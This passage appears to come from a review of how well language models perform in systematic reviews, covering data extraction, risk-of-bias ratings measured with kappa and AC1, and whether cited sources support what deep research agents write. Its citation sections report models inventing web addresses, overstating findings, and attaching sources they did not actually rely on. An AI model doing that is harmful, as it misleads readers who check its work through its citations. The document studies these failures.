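Agreement scores can't be converted into accuracy rates. In *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, the model agreed with human reviewers on 92.4% of the data and made errors in 5.2%. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* (2025) reports that a customised ChatGPT agreed with human extraction on 91% of items in one review and 89% in another. Two extractors can agree because both left an entry blank or made the same mistake, and when a model and a human disagree, the model may be right.

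Accuracy has a similar weakness because it can include credit for correctly leaving entries blank, which makes the higher scores from developers difficult to judge. Tang and colleagues, half of whom work at Elicit, reported an extraction accuracy of 95.6% in November 2026. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025), by the developers of the automated review system otto-SR, reported 93.1% for the system and 79.7% for people. Either developer score could result from many trivial errors or from a few that reverse a result.

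Small tests can't show whether a model meets the 2% limit, even when the model is recent. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on eight orthopaedic studies with 48 fields each, or 384 in all. If a model made major errors in eight of those fields, its observed rate would be about 2%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 1% to 4%.

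## Judging risk of bias and certainty of evidence

Pooling can't correct for a badly run trial, and because it gives more weight to precise trials, a large flawed trial influences the result more than a small sound one. *RoB 2* (Sterne, 2019) defines bias as a systematic deviation from the effect that a large randomised trial without flaws would find. Recruiting more patients narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove this deviation. Reviewers therefore use the risk-of-bias ratings when they decide how far to trust the pooled result.

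### From the trial report to a rating

RoB 2 has five domains: the randomisation process, deviations from the intended treatment, missing outcome data, measurement of the outcome, and selection of the reported result. In each domain, the reviewer answers "signalling questions" with yes, probably yes, probably no, no or no information. An algorithm turns the answers into a proposed rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk. The overall rating is normally the worst of the five domain ratings, though concerns in several domains can add up to high risk (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024, *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*). Reviewers may override the algorithm if they give reasons.

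The first domain includes allocation concealment, which means that nobody enrolling patients can find out which treatment the next patient will get. A doctor who can see the assignment list might delay enrolling a frail patient until the preferred treatment comes up, and the groups would then differ before treatment began. Concealment differs from blinding, which hides the treatment after assignment and is often impossible in trials of surgery.

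If a trial report states that an independent psychologist generated the randomisation list with a spreadsheet's random-number function, but not who held the list, the answer to the domain's first signalling question, whether the sequence was random, is "yes". The answer to the second, whether the sequence was concealed until patients were assigned, is "no information". If the answer to the third, whether differences between the groups at the start suggested a problem, is "no", the algorithm proposes a rating of "some concerns". The rating would be "low" if the report clearly described how the list was concealed, and "high" if the doctors could see it.

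However, Higgins and colleagues allow a reviewer to answer "probably yes" on concealment when the article doesn't describe it, if an experienced trials unit ran a large trial for regulatory purposes. That answer then leads to a rating of "low risk". *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of reasoning in Cochrane reviews. Its three reviewers re-judged 40 of the included trials, counting only what the articles reported. Their ratings for randomisation matched the Cochrane ratings in 80% of the trials, and the disagreements in the other 20% were not due to carelessness on either side.

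### Why the same ratings can give high or low agreement

If nearly every trial gets the same rating, two people will agree most of the time even if neither reads carefully. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula but estimates chance agreement differently. (AC2 is a version that gives partial credit for near misses, such as "low" against "some concerns".)

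Suppose two raters judge 100 studies. They agree that 94 have a low risk of bias and that 1 has a high risk. Rater A says low and rater B says high for 3 of the other 5, and the reverse for the remaining 2. Their raw agreement is 95%.

Rater A rated 97 of 100 studies low, rater B rated 96 low, and they agreed on 95. For kappa, chance agreement is (0.97 × 0.96) + (0.03 × 0.04) = 0.9324, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.9324) / (1 − 0.9324), or about 0.26. For AC1, chance agreement is based on the average share of low ratings, 0.965. It is 2 × 0.965 × 0.035 = 0.068, so AC1 is about 0.95.

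Both results are accurate. The raters agreed about almost every study, but they agreed on only one of the six that at least one of them called high risk.

For a review, the disagreement about high-risk studies usually matters more, and a high AC1 can hide it completely. If rater A had rated all 100 studies low risk without opening them, raw agreement with rater B would be 96%, AC1 would be 0.96 and kappa would be 0. Tests should also report the share of high-risk studies that the model found. Only 12 of the 222 evaluations in *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis* used a measure of agreement such as kappa.

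### How often trained reviewers agree

Agreement between human raters is a low baseline for language models. *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment* (Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies by Minozzi and colleagues. In the first, four raters applied RoB 2 to 70 trials on unrelated topics, and kappa for the overall rating was 0.16. In the second, the trials were on a similar topic. Kappa was −0.15 in a practice round, which is worse than chance, but reached 0.42 after the raters wrote guidance for that topic.

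That improvement suggests that much of the disagreement came from unstated conventions, such as how much missing data is too much. A model given only the general RoB 2 guidance also lacks a team's conventions, so the team should probably include them in the prompt.

### Tests of models

In the 2025 validation, Eisele-Metzger and colleagues compared Claude 2's ratings with the published ratings of 100 trials from 78 Cochrane reviews. Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, made the same kind of comparison for ChatGPT-4o on 75 trials, but with Cochrane's older tool, RoB 1, in which reviewers judge each domain directly. They gave the model only the methods text.

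Two papers tested later models. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) had four models rate 100 trials with each tool. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT o3's ratings with published ratings and with those of a panel of three people who hadn't seen the published ratings.

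| Raters compared | Trials | Tool | Agreement (on the overall rating unless stated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 2 and Cochrane authors, February 2024 (Eisele-Metzger and colleagues) | 100 | RoB 2 | 41%, kappa 0.22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Cochrane authors, 2024 (Huang, Lai and colleagues) | 40 | RoB 2 | 57.5% or 70%, depending on the type of effect |
| ChatGPT-4o and Cochrane authors, February 2025 (Rose and colleagues) | 75 | RoB 1 | 51%, kappa 0.22 |
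| Four models and published ratings, March to May 2025 (Nyrhi and colleagues) | 100 | RoB 1 | kappa 0.27 to 0.39 across the seven domains |
| The same four models and published ratings | 100 | RoB 2 | kappa 0.06 to 0.13 |
| ChatGPT o3 and the panel, April to May 2025 (Gandhi and colleagues) | 50 | RoB 2 | 46%, kappa 0.23 |
| Published review authors and the panel | 50 | RoB 2 | 54%, kappa 0.36 |
| Members of the panel with one another | 50 | RoB 2 | 70%, kappa 0.56 |

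Claude 2's kappa of 0.22 doesn't show that it was as good as a trained reviewer, even though it is higher than the 0.16 for Minozzi's four raters. The trials were different, and Eisele-Metzger and colleagues used a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. They also compared Claude with a review team's agreed ratings, which are probably less erratic than one person's.

Gandhi and colleagues' comparison is fairer, because the model and the review authors rated the same trials and were judged against the same panel. On the overall rating, o3 matched the panel on only four fewer trials than the review authors did. They differed more in their high-risk ratings. The panel rated 11 trials high risk, and o3 and the review authors each identified 5 of them. But o3 also rated 12 other trials high risk, compared with one for the review authors. Gandhi and colleagues call o3 more conservative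 than people, and it was stricter here, but it identified no more of the panel's high-risk trials than the review authors did.

In Nyrhi and colleagues' RoB 2 test, the model with the highest agreement scores was the least useful for finding trials at high risk of bias. Gemini Flash 2.0 had the highest kappa (0.13) and AC2 (0.45) but found only 5% of these trials. ChatGPT o3 had the lowest AC2 (0.17) and found 55%.

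Other models were too lenient, so a team can't assume that a model will err on the side of caution. Claude 2 and the Cochrane authors were at opposite extremes on 18 domain ratings, and Claude chose "low" for 16 of them. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues checked all 18 against the trial reports. They agreed with Cochrane on six and with Claude on none, and rated the other 12 "some concerns". ChatGPT-4o rated 12 of 53 high-risk trials as low risk, although it had less text to work from than the Cochrane authors.

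Eisele-Metzger and colleagues cite a 2024 test with much higher agreement, a kappa of 0.96, but it covered 30 trials from three reviews and used a modified RoB 1 with only two possible ratings. Fewer categories leave less room to disagree. When Rose and colleagues merged "unclear" with "high", ChatGPT-4o's agreement rose from 51% to 71% with no change in its answers. In *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis*, Clark, Barton and colleagues (2025) found error rates from 10% to 56% in three earlier studies, a range that could reflect different tools and categories.

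A simpler tool may also help. *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models* (Vidor, Casiraghi and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in May 2025 with ROBUST-RCT, a newer tool with six items. The models' agreement with the human consensus, measured by AC2, ranged from 0.46 to 0.69. The study included only nine trials. Agreement among the human raters was 0.49, but this was measured with a form of kappa, so it isn't comparable with the models' AC2 scores.

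### Results by domain

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, tested more recent models on 201 trials with published RoB 2 ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 68% of the domain ratings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched 61%, and GPT 5.1 matched 55%. In the table, percentages are raw agreement and decimals are kappa.

| Domain | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Cochrane authors | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and re-judging reviewers | Gemini 3.1 Pro and published ratings | ChatGPT o3 and the panel | Review authors and the panel |
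| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Randomisation | 75% | 85% | 71% | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Deviations from treatment | 50% to 57.5% | 55% to 65% | 56% | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Missing data | 70% | 84% | 60% | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Outcome measurement | 67.5% | 76% | 84% | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Selective reporting | 74% | 94% | 69% | 0.37 | 0.22 |

Models did worst on deviations from the intended treatment. The answers in this domain depend on whether the review is about the effect of being assigned a treatment or of sticking to it, and the reviewer has to judge whether any deviations would have happened outside a trial. People had more trouble with outcome measurement. When patients knew their treatment and scored their own pain, Huang, Lai and colleagues' reviewers counted the outcome as open to influence, but some Cochrane authors didn't because another assessor was blinded.

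The models struggle partly because they misapply the algorithm. Only 45% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's assessments were consistent at every step, meaning its ratings followed from its own answers. Even consistent ratings can be wrong, since a model can apply the rules correctly to wrong answers. When Huang, Tang and colleagues used software to apply the algorithm to the models' answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 68% to 71% and that of Qwen3 32B, a small open model, rose from 35% to 58%.

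Claude 3.5 Sonnet seemed to gain even more from this. For trials judged on the effect of sticking to treatment, its agreement with the reviewers on deviations rose from 55% to 95%. But the reviewers had rated 19 of those 20 trials high risk, so always answering "high" would also have scored 95%.

In a separate test on RoB 1 trials, Huang, Tang and colleagues also report that between 32% and 48% of ratings were correct "blind guesses". This probably overstates guessing, because they counted a correct rating as a guess if the passage the model quoted overlapped with the expert's by less than 80%. A model that quoted a second relevant sentence could therefore fail. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate was 46.5% with a 90% threshold and 3.1% with a 10% threshold.

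Models are attractive for this task because they are fast. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 1.9 minutes per trial, while the human reviewers took 31.5. Thomas and Hair explain that RAISE requires validation within the review for this task, but a typical review has few trials to validate on. If a review included 29 trials and 22% were at high risk of bias, the rate the panel found, the team would have about six high-risk trials to test the model on. The team would probably do better to have the model rate every trial as an extra assessor and recheck the trials where the model and the reviewers disagree.

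### Selective reporting without the protocol

Suppose a trial's protocol named pain at 24 weeks as the main outcome, but the article reports only the 12-week result, which was better. The article may look complete, and a reviewer can detect the switch only by comparing the article with the protocol or registry entry. The reviewer also has to check that the plan was final before the investigators had unblinded results. Without such a plan, the RoB 2 algorithm doesn't propose low risk.

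Neither a model nor a person can make this comparison from the article alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's agreement with Cochrane authors, who could consult other documents, was 74%. Its agreement was 94% with reviewers who re-judged using only the article, but this shows only that the model and those reviewers responded similarly to the same missing information.

A model needs a trial's protocol or registry entry to judge selective reporting, but having it may not be enough. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues had Claude 2 condense the protocol or registry entry for the 84 trials that had one, then gave it the condensed version. Selective reporting still had the lowest kappa of any domain (0.10), partly because Claude's judgments did not take into account documents it had been given or the absence of a plan. Condensing the documents may have removed important details.

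Nyrhi and colleagues' models failed to fetch public protocols even after identifying the registration number. They ran in their basic chat mode, so some may not have had web access. When the researchers substituted the published ratings wherever a model had attributed its rating to a missing protocol, kappa for this domain rose to about 0.95 for the two best models. This substitution was bound to raise agreement, but a kappa that high suggests that the models' ratings differed from the published ones for few other reasons in this domain. ChatGPT o3 had web browsing in Gandhi and colleagues' test, and its kappa of 0.37 was at least as good as the review authors' 0.22, though both estimates are very imprecise. A team can avoid the retrieval problem by uploading the version of the registry entry that predates the results.

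### Certainty across studies

RoB 2 rates one result from one trial, whereas GRADE rates all the evidence on an outcome. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty. If trials at high risk of bias carry most of the weight in the meta-analysis, reviewers might lower the rating to moderate. If the confidence interval also includes both a worthwhile benefit and no benefit, they might reduce it again, to low. *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) describes three considerations that can raise the rating, mainly for non-randomised studies. Cochrane's guidance is that, ideally, two people rate certainty independently and agree on any reduction.

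Rating the risk of bias in single trials addresses only one of GRADE's five reasons for lowering certainty, and errors in those ratings carry over into the judgment of certainty. In Gandhi and colleagues' sample, o3 rated 34% of trials as high risk, compared with 12% in the published ratings. That difference could easily decide whether a team lowers certainty. Of the other four reasons, inconsistency and imprecision depend on the combined results, indirectness depends on the review question, and publication bias depends partly on unpublished studies.

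A test of GRADE ratings should score the reasons as well as the final level, because two raters can reach the same level for entirely different reasons. One might rate the evidence "low" because of risk of bias and imprecision, and another because of inconsistency and indirectness.

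## Whether cited sources support what the model writes

Reviewers record the reasons for their ratings so that readers can check the ratings. When a retrieval-grounded model writes the text, readers can usually check it only through its citations. Human authors also cite sources that don't support what they write, so a model needn't be perfect to match them. But a review team needs to know what share of a model's citations don't support its text, and published estimates range from a few percent to well over half.

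### Four ways a citation can fail

Suppose a model writes that mindfulness training doubled the number of adults who quit smoking, and cites a trial. This citation can fail in four ways:

- The source doesn't exist, because the model invented the paper or its web address.
- The source exists but is off topic, such as a trial of mindfulness for back pain.
- The source is on topic but doesn't support the claim. The trial did test mindfulness in smokers, for example, but found only a small and uncertain benefit.
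- The source supports the claim, but the model didn't rely on it. The model wrote the sentence from its training or from another page, then attached a paper that happened to agree.

Invented web addresses are the easiest failure to detect, and they seem to be getting rarer. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested about 23,000 addresses from ten models and agents of 2024 and 2025. They counted an address as fabricated if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, a web archive, had no copy of it. The models fabricated 3% to 13% of their addresses by this definition, and 5% to 18% were dead when pages that had once existed were included. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research agent had the highest rate on both measures. Rao and colleagues call their fabrication rates conservative, but a genuine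 page that has gone offline would also count as fabricated if the archive never saved it.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used the same categories for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in September 2026 and found fabrication rates of only 1% to 2%.

A model can cite a real paper that doesn't support its claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,649 genuine citations that three models gave in answers to biomedical research questions. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37% of cases, partly supported it in 47%, and didn't support it at all in 16%, although a second judge put this last share at 11%. Nearly three quarters of the citations came from one model, DeepSeek-V4, so the totals mostly reflect that model's results.

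In the fourth failure, the source supports the sentence, but the model did not rely on the source when writing it. The model might have written the same sentence if the trial had found the opposite, and comparing the sentence with its source won't reveal this. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) calls this post-rationalization and reports it in up to 57% of citations. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) added a control that the earlier method lacked and estimated a much lower rate, roughly one citation in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. Both papers use "faithfulness" to mean that the model relied on the source. Most other researchers use it to mean that the source supports the claim, so a "citation faithfulness" score could measure either.

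### How a checker scores a report

An automatic checker splits the report into claims and pairs each one with its citation. It then downloads the cited pages, and an LLM judge decides whether each source supports its claim.

A citation-support score depends a lot on how the checker splits sentences into claims and whether it accepts partial support. For example, a model might write "Mindfulness training raised quit rates at six months and reduced relapse over two years" and cite a trial that followed people for only six months. The trial can support the first half of the sentence but not the second. A checker that treats the sentence as one claim will score it 0 out of 1 if it requires full support, or 1 out of 1 if it accepts partial support. A checker that splits the sentence into two claims will score it 1 out of 2.

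*CompareDR* (2026), a test of deep research reports, uses a checking prompt that grades a source as "partial" if it supports only one component of a claim. Counting partial support as a pass can change the result a lot. In *OpenBioRQ*, it raised the share of citations that passed from 37% to 84%. In *DealsFlow* (2026), where two people rated 240 cited claims in reports on start-up companies, it raised the result only from 84% to 93%.

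Two measures summarise the judgments:

citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

citation recall = claims that their citations support / all claims that need a citation

Suppose a report makes 100 claims that need a citation. The model gives one citation for each of 70 claims, and 56 of those citations support their claims. Precision is 80% (56 of 70 citations), and recall is 56% (56 of 100 claims). Because uncited claims lower recall but not precision, a model can raise its precision by citing only the claims that are easiest to support.

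Confusingly, some researchers also use "precision" and "recall" to compare the papers a model cited with the papers it should have cited. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) uses the terms this way and reports claim support separately. Under this definition, a report could have perfect precision and recall and still misdescribe every paper.

### Working links and unsupported claims

In *Cited but Not Verified* (May 2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues gave 14 models a search tool and asked them to write reports with citations on 130 questions from two public benchmarks. The table shows results for eight of the models.

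| Model | Working links | Source on topic | Claim supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

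For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94% of links worked, and all 11 frontier models cited pages on the right topic more than 80% of the time. Yet among those 11, the share of claims that the cited sources supported ranged from 39% to 77%. A reader would therefore learn almost nothing about whether the sources support the claims by checking that a few links open and look relevant. Newer models weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2.

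Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls two of the models could make. As the number of calls rose from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though nearly all the links still worked and were on topic. If this holds generally, it is a problem for systematic reviews, which depend on thorough searching.

These numbers are less reliable than they look, though. The two-call scores could come from as few as 14 citations for GPT-5.4 (11 of 14) and 5 for Opus 4.6 (4 of 5). In the main test, where every frontier model made at least 73 calls, GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, higher than its score at any setting of 10 or more calls in the search-depth test. The main test may also have used fewer than 130 questions per model, because every success rate in its results is a multiple of one thirtieth, such as 83.3% or 96.7%, and 130 questions can't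 produce those percentages.

The scoring method probably lowers the support figures. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the checker applies it to every earlier uncited sentence in it. If a paragraph contains a general remark, the model's own inference and then a trial result with a citation, the trial has to support all three. The checker also grades each source separately. A sentence that correctly compares two trials and cites both can fail twice, because neither paper contains the whole comparison. Longer searches probably produce more sentences of this kind, which may explain part of the fall.

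The judge may also have received too little of each source. For the topic check, Onweller and colleagues cut each page to its first 5,000 characters, roughly an abstract and the start of an introduction. They don't state a limit for the support check, but their algorithm passes the same fetched text to both checks. If the cut applied to both, the judge would have marked many correct claims from results sections as unsupported.

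Onweller and colleagues calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions. That is enough to detect a very unreliable judge, but too few to measure a moderate error rate precisely. If the judge were right in 90 of 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from 83% to 94%.

### Why other tests give different figures

*DeepResearch Bench* (June 2025), one of the two sources of Onweller and colleagues' questions, reported much higher support than they did. Most of the systems it tested had a "citation accuracy" of 78% to 94%. Three of Perplexity's Sonar search models scored lower, at 39% to 74%. Because the two studies share some questions, harder questions can explain only part of the gap.

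Citation accuracy in *DeepResearch Bench* is a form of precision, measured only on statements that carry a web address. The benchmark merges statements that repeat the same fact from the same page, then uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether the cited page supports each statement. It compared its report-quality scores with human ratings, but that comparison didn't cover the citation judgments.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured both precision and recall for one system, Nvidia's AI-Q, on 50 of the benchmark's questions. Precision was 88% and recall was 65%, so how accurate the same reports appear depends on which measure a researcher uses.

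*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a checker called SourceCheckup on seven models' answers to 800 medical questions. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the responses contained at least one. Across all seven models, 50% to 90% of responses weren't fully supported. An earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), found that the checker agreed with a consensus of three doctors 88% of the time.

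As with SciLitBench's whole-paper scores, a response fails if it contains a single mistake. With five statements per response, only 17% of responses would pass if mistakes were independent. About half passed, which suggests that unsupported statements were concentrated in certain responses.

Amani and colleagues counted every claim in a response, including those with no citation. The citation directly after a claim supported it in only 30% to 46% of cases. For 14% to 53% of claims, depending on the platform, the support was in a page the model had retrieved but never cited. Another 15% to 20% had no support in anything the model retrieved. The study used everyday conversations and prompts, so its figures may not apply to research reports.

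| Test | What the score counts | Share with support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *DealsFlow*, 2026 | Cited claims, rated by people | 84% fully |
| *DeepResearch Bench*, 2025 | Cited statements, duplicates merged | 39% to 94% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | Statements in medical answers from GPT-4o with search | About 70% |
| Onweller and colleagues, 2026 | Each claim with each of its sources, plus earlier uncited sentences | 39% to 77% for frontier models |
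| Hirsch and colleagues, 2026 | All sentences that need a citation, three open-source systems | 7%, 29% and 59% |
| Amani and colleagues, 2026 | All claims, checked against the citation that follows | 30% to 46% |

The tests also used different models, so the table can't show how much of the variation comes from differences in counting. It would be unsafe to treat any two rows as a trend over time.

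### Errors by the judge

Automatic checkers can disagree widely about how many citations in the same answers are unsupported. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared five checkers on identical answers to scientific questions. The share of citations flagged as unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the checker.

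Much of that difference came from strict checkers rejecting good citations. On 208 pairs with human labels, GPT-4o caught 92% of the unsupported pairs but accepted only 46% of the supported ones. AttrScore-3B, a small specialised model, accepted 90% of the supported pairs but caught only 54% of the unsupported ones. The checkers also flagged different citations, with pairwise agreement of 0.27 to 0.30 among three of them. Two checkers that each flagged 100 citations and had 30 in common would have an agreement of 0.30.

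A judge's overall accuracy doesn't show whether it accepts too many citations or too few. Suppose 60 of a report's 100 citations support their claims. A strict judge that accepts 48 of those 60 and 4 of the other 40 makes 84 correct decisions and reports 52% support. A lenient judge that accepts 57 of the 60 and 12 of the 40 makes 85 correct decisions but reports 69% support.

Choosing a more expensive judge may not help much. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), from the same group as Onweller, tested eight judges on 624 pairs of claims and sources, many with deliberate errors. One claim described a Taylor series as a finite sum but cited a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one. When the judges assessed whether sources supported the claims, their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number, ranged from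 0.65 to 0.75, and the confidence intervals all overlapped.

Only 18% of the pairs in this test had real support, so the test is harder than checking an ordinary report. The labels are also not fully independent of the judges. Six models proposed the labels before a person reviewed them all, and two of those six were among the eight judges tested, including Claude Opus 4.6, which scored highest on support.

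Even people sometimes disagree about whether a source supports a claim. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators agreed on 43 of 49 claims. Three LLM judges matched one annotator on 80% to 90% of a larger sample and the other on 90% to 95% of a different sample. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the first annotator had accepted, apparently because it was stricter about mild overstatement.

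### Claims stronger than their sources

Overstatement is the error that a yes-or-no check handles worst. If a trial found that exercise reduced knee pain in women over 12 weeks, and a report cites it for the claim that exercise relieves arthritis pain, one judge might accept the citation and another might reject it. The missing limits matter in a systematic review because they determine which patients the finding applies to.

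Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, measured this in October 2026 with some of the newest models. Their method extracts a report's main conclusions, then runs two agents over all the documents the report cites. One looks for evidence for each conclusion, and the other for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A judge then rates each conclusion from 1 (no overstatement) to 5. The table gives the results for the largest of their four question sets.

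| System | Materially overstated (3 or more) | Severely overstated (4 or more) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 27% | 2% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

The ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages. Two people rated 73 of the claims, and one of them gave a 3 or higher to only 62% of the claims that the judge had scored 3 or higher. The two people gave the same score only 58% of the time.

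Part of the cause seems to be that the models rarely open the documents they cite. GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% of its cited documents, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. Snippets that short would often leave out a trial's limitations.

Models from late 2026 also overstate how closely a paper matches a question. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) gave six systems, including OpenAI's Astra, papers related to a research question. Independent checks rejected 26 of the 38 claims that a paper was a near match (68%, with a very wide confidence interval of 38% to 100%). A review team that asked a model whether its question had already been answered could abandon a worthwhile review.

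### Where the errors enter

A deep research agent is often several models working in sequence. A searcher summarises web pages, a researcher turns the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report. Hirsch and colleagues (August 2026) tested three open-source systems on 20 questions, checking each model's output against only the text it had received. This let them trace each bad citation to the step that introduced it.

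In AI-Q, the orchestrator introduced 85% of the errors in the final reports, even though the researcher made mistakes more often (in 71% of its sampled sentences, compared with 31% of the orchestrator's). Many of the researcher's incorrect sentences presumably never reached the final reports.

About 31% of the final errors were hallucinations, where the text went beyond what the model had read. In the rest, the sentence agreed with the orchestrator's or researcher's input but had no citation, had too few, or relied on uncited notes. A sentence that its citations don't support may therefore still be true, but a reviewer would have to find the right source, which may take as long as writing the sentence from scratch.

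Of the other two systems, MS-Agent sometimes cited the identifiers of its own internal notes instead of the original documents. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model, often attached a precise but invented statistic to a real source, and 95% of its errors were hallucinations. The tracing also makes mistakes. Its automatic labels matched the human labels on 76% of 50 sentences from AI-Q.

### Remedies and their measured effects

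Developers can give the model more of each source before it writes, have it verify findings as it writes, or run a separate check on the finished text. *PANINI-DR* (2026) tested the second approach with an agent that must verify an intermediate finding before building on it.

| Remedy | Measure | Without | With | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Link-checking tool | Dead links, three models | 4.9% to 16.0% | 0.1% to 0.8% | Rao and colleagues |
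| 1,500 characters of each source instead of 400 | Cited claims with support | 45% | 58% | Chaganti |
| Source snippets instead of the researcher's notes | Citation recall | 64.5% | 69.7% | Hirsch and colleagues |
| Instruction not to use uncited information | Citation recall | 64.5% | 69.6% | Hirsch and colleagues |
| Full documents and instructions to match claims to evidence | Overstated claims, GPT Luna 5.6 | 29% | 12% | Singha Roy and colleagues |
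| The same | Overstated claims, Claude Sonnet 5 | 61% | 25% | Singha Roy and colleagues |
| Verification before reuse | Observed-support score, 150 questions | 54.7% | 70.7% | *PANINI-DR* |

The link checker has the largest effect, but it fixes only the first failure, so a working link to the wrong paper still passes. It also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the final addresses, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visits. The model must also use the checker properly. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, called it and then kept proposing addresses the checker had already flagged.

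Giving the model more text helps up to a point. In Chaganti's test of a model small enough for a laptop, most of the improvement came from the first increase, from 400 to 800 characters, and 42% of cited claims still lacked support at 1,500 characters. For the two larger models in Singha Roy and colleagues' test, full documents alone reduced overstated claims only to 23% and 51%. The large gains came from combining the documents with the instructions. This suggests that the models can write more carefully when they have the evidence, but don't do so by default.

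Passage-level citation points to the exact paragraph instead of the whole paper, so a person can check a claim in seconds. The closest result to a measured gain came when Hirsch and colleagues replaced notes with snippets from single documents. This improved recall and raised precision from 88% to 94%. The gain in recall was only slightly larger than the standard error of each estimate (about four points), so it needs a larger test. A snippet can also lose its context, although that happened in only 4% of those they checked in AI-Q.

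Verification while writing takes more computation. The agent in *PANINI-DR* gained 7 to 16 points on three benchmarks but processed two to six times as much text.

Checking the finished claims can remove many of the wrong ones, along with some correct ones. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, the systems' own checks rejected 21 of the 26 wrong claims and kept 9 of the 12 correct ones. This raised the share of correct claims from 32% (12 of 38) to 64% (9 of 14).

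Asking a model to revise the whole report is riskier. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), 68% of the reports from Perplexity's Sonar agent had no citations left after the agent reflected on its own draft. OpenAI's agent lost an average of seven supported claims per report when it revised. A checking pass should therefore probably mark problems without changing the text.

Goo and colleagues built a checker that works roughly this way. It tests each citation, looks for a better passage among those already retrieved if the test fails, and flags whatever it can't repair. To choose the cut-off for flagging, it uses n citations that people have already labelled unsupported. The checker scores each one and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. It then takes as its cut-off the score in position

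k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the share of bad citations the team is willing to miss and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 labelled citations and α = 10%, k is 90. The checker flags every new citation that scores no higher than the 90th, and the chance that it catches a new unsupported citation is at least 90%.

This guarantee holds only if the new unsupported citations resemble the labelled ones. A team reviewing surgical trials couldn't safely reuse a cut-off from another field, and would need people to label unsupported citations from its own. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms, so a weak checker could meet it by flagging nearly every citation.

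People therefore still have to read the sources. In *DealsFlow*, the two reviewers checked every cited claim, and 14 of 20 reports needed at least one correction. Twelve of the 29 corrections toned down overstated or partly supported claims, and eight removed or replaced unsupported ones. Six added important points that the reports had left out.

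## How often human authors misquote their sources

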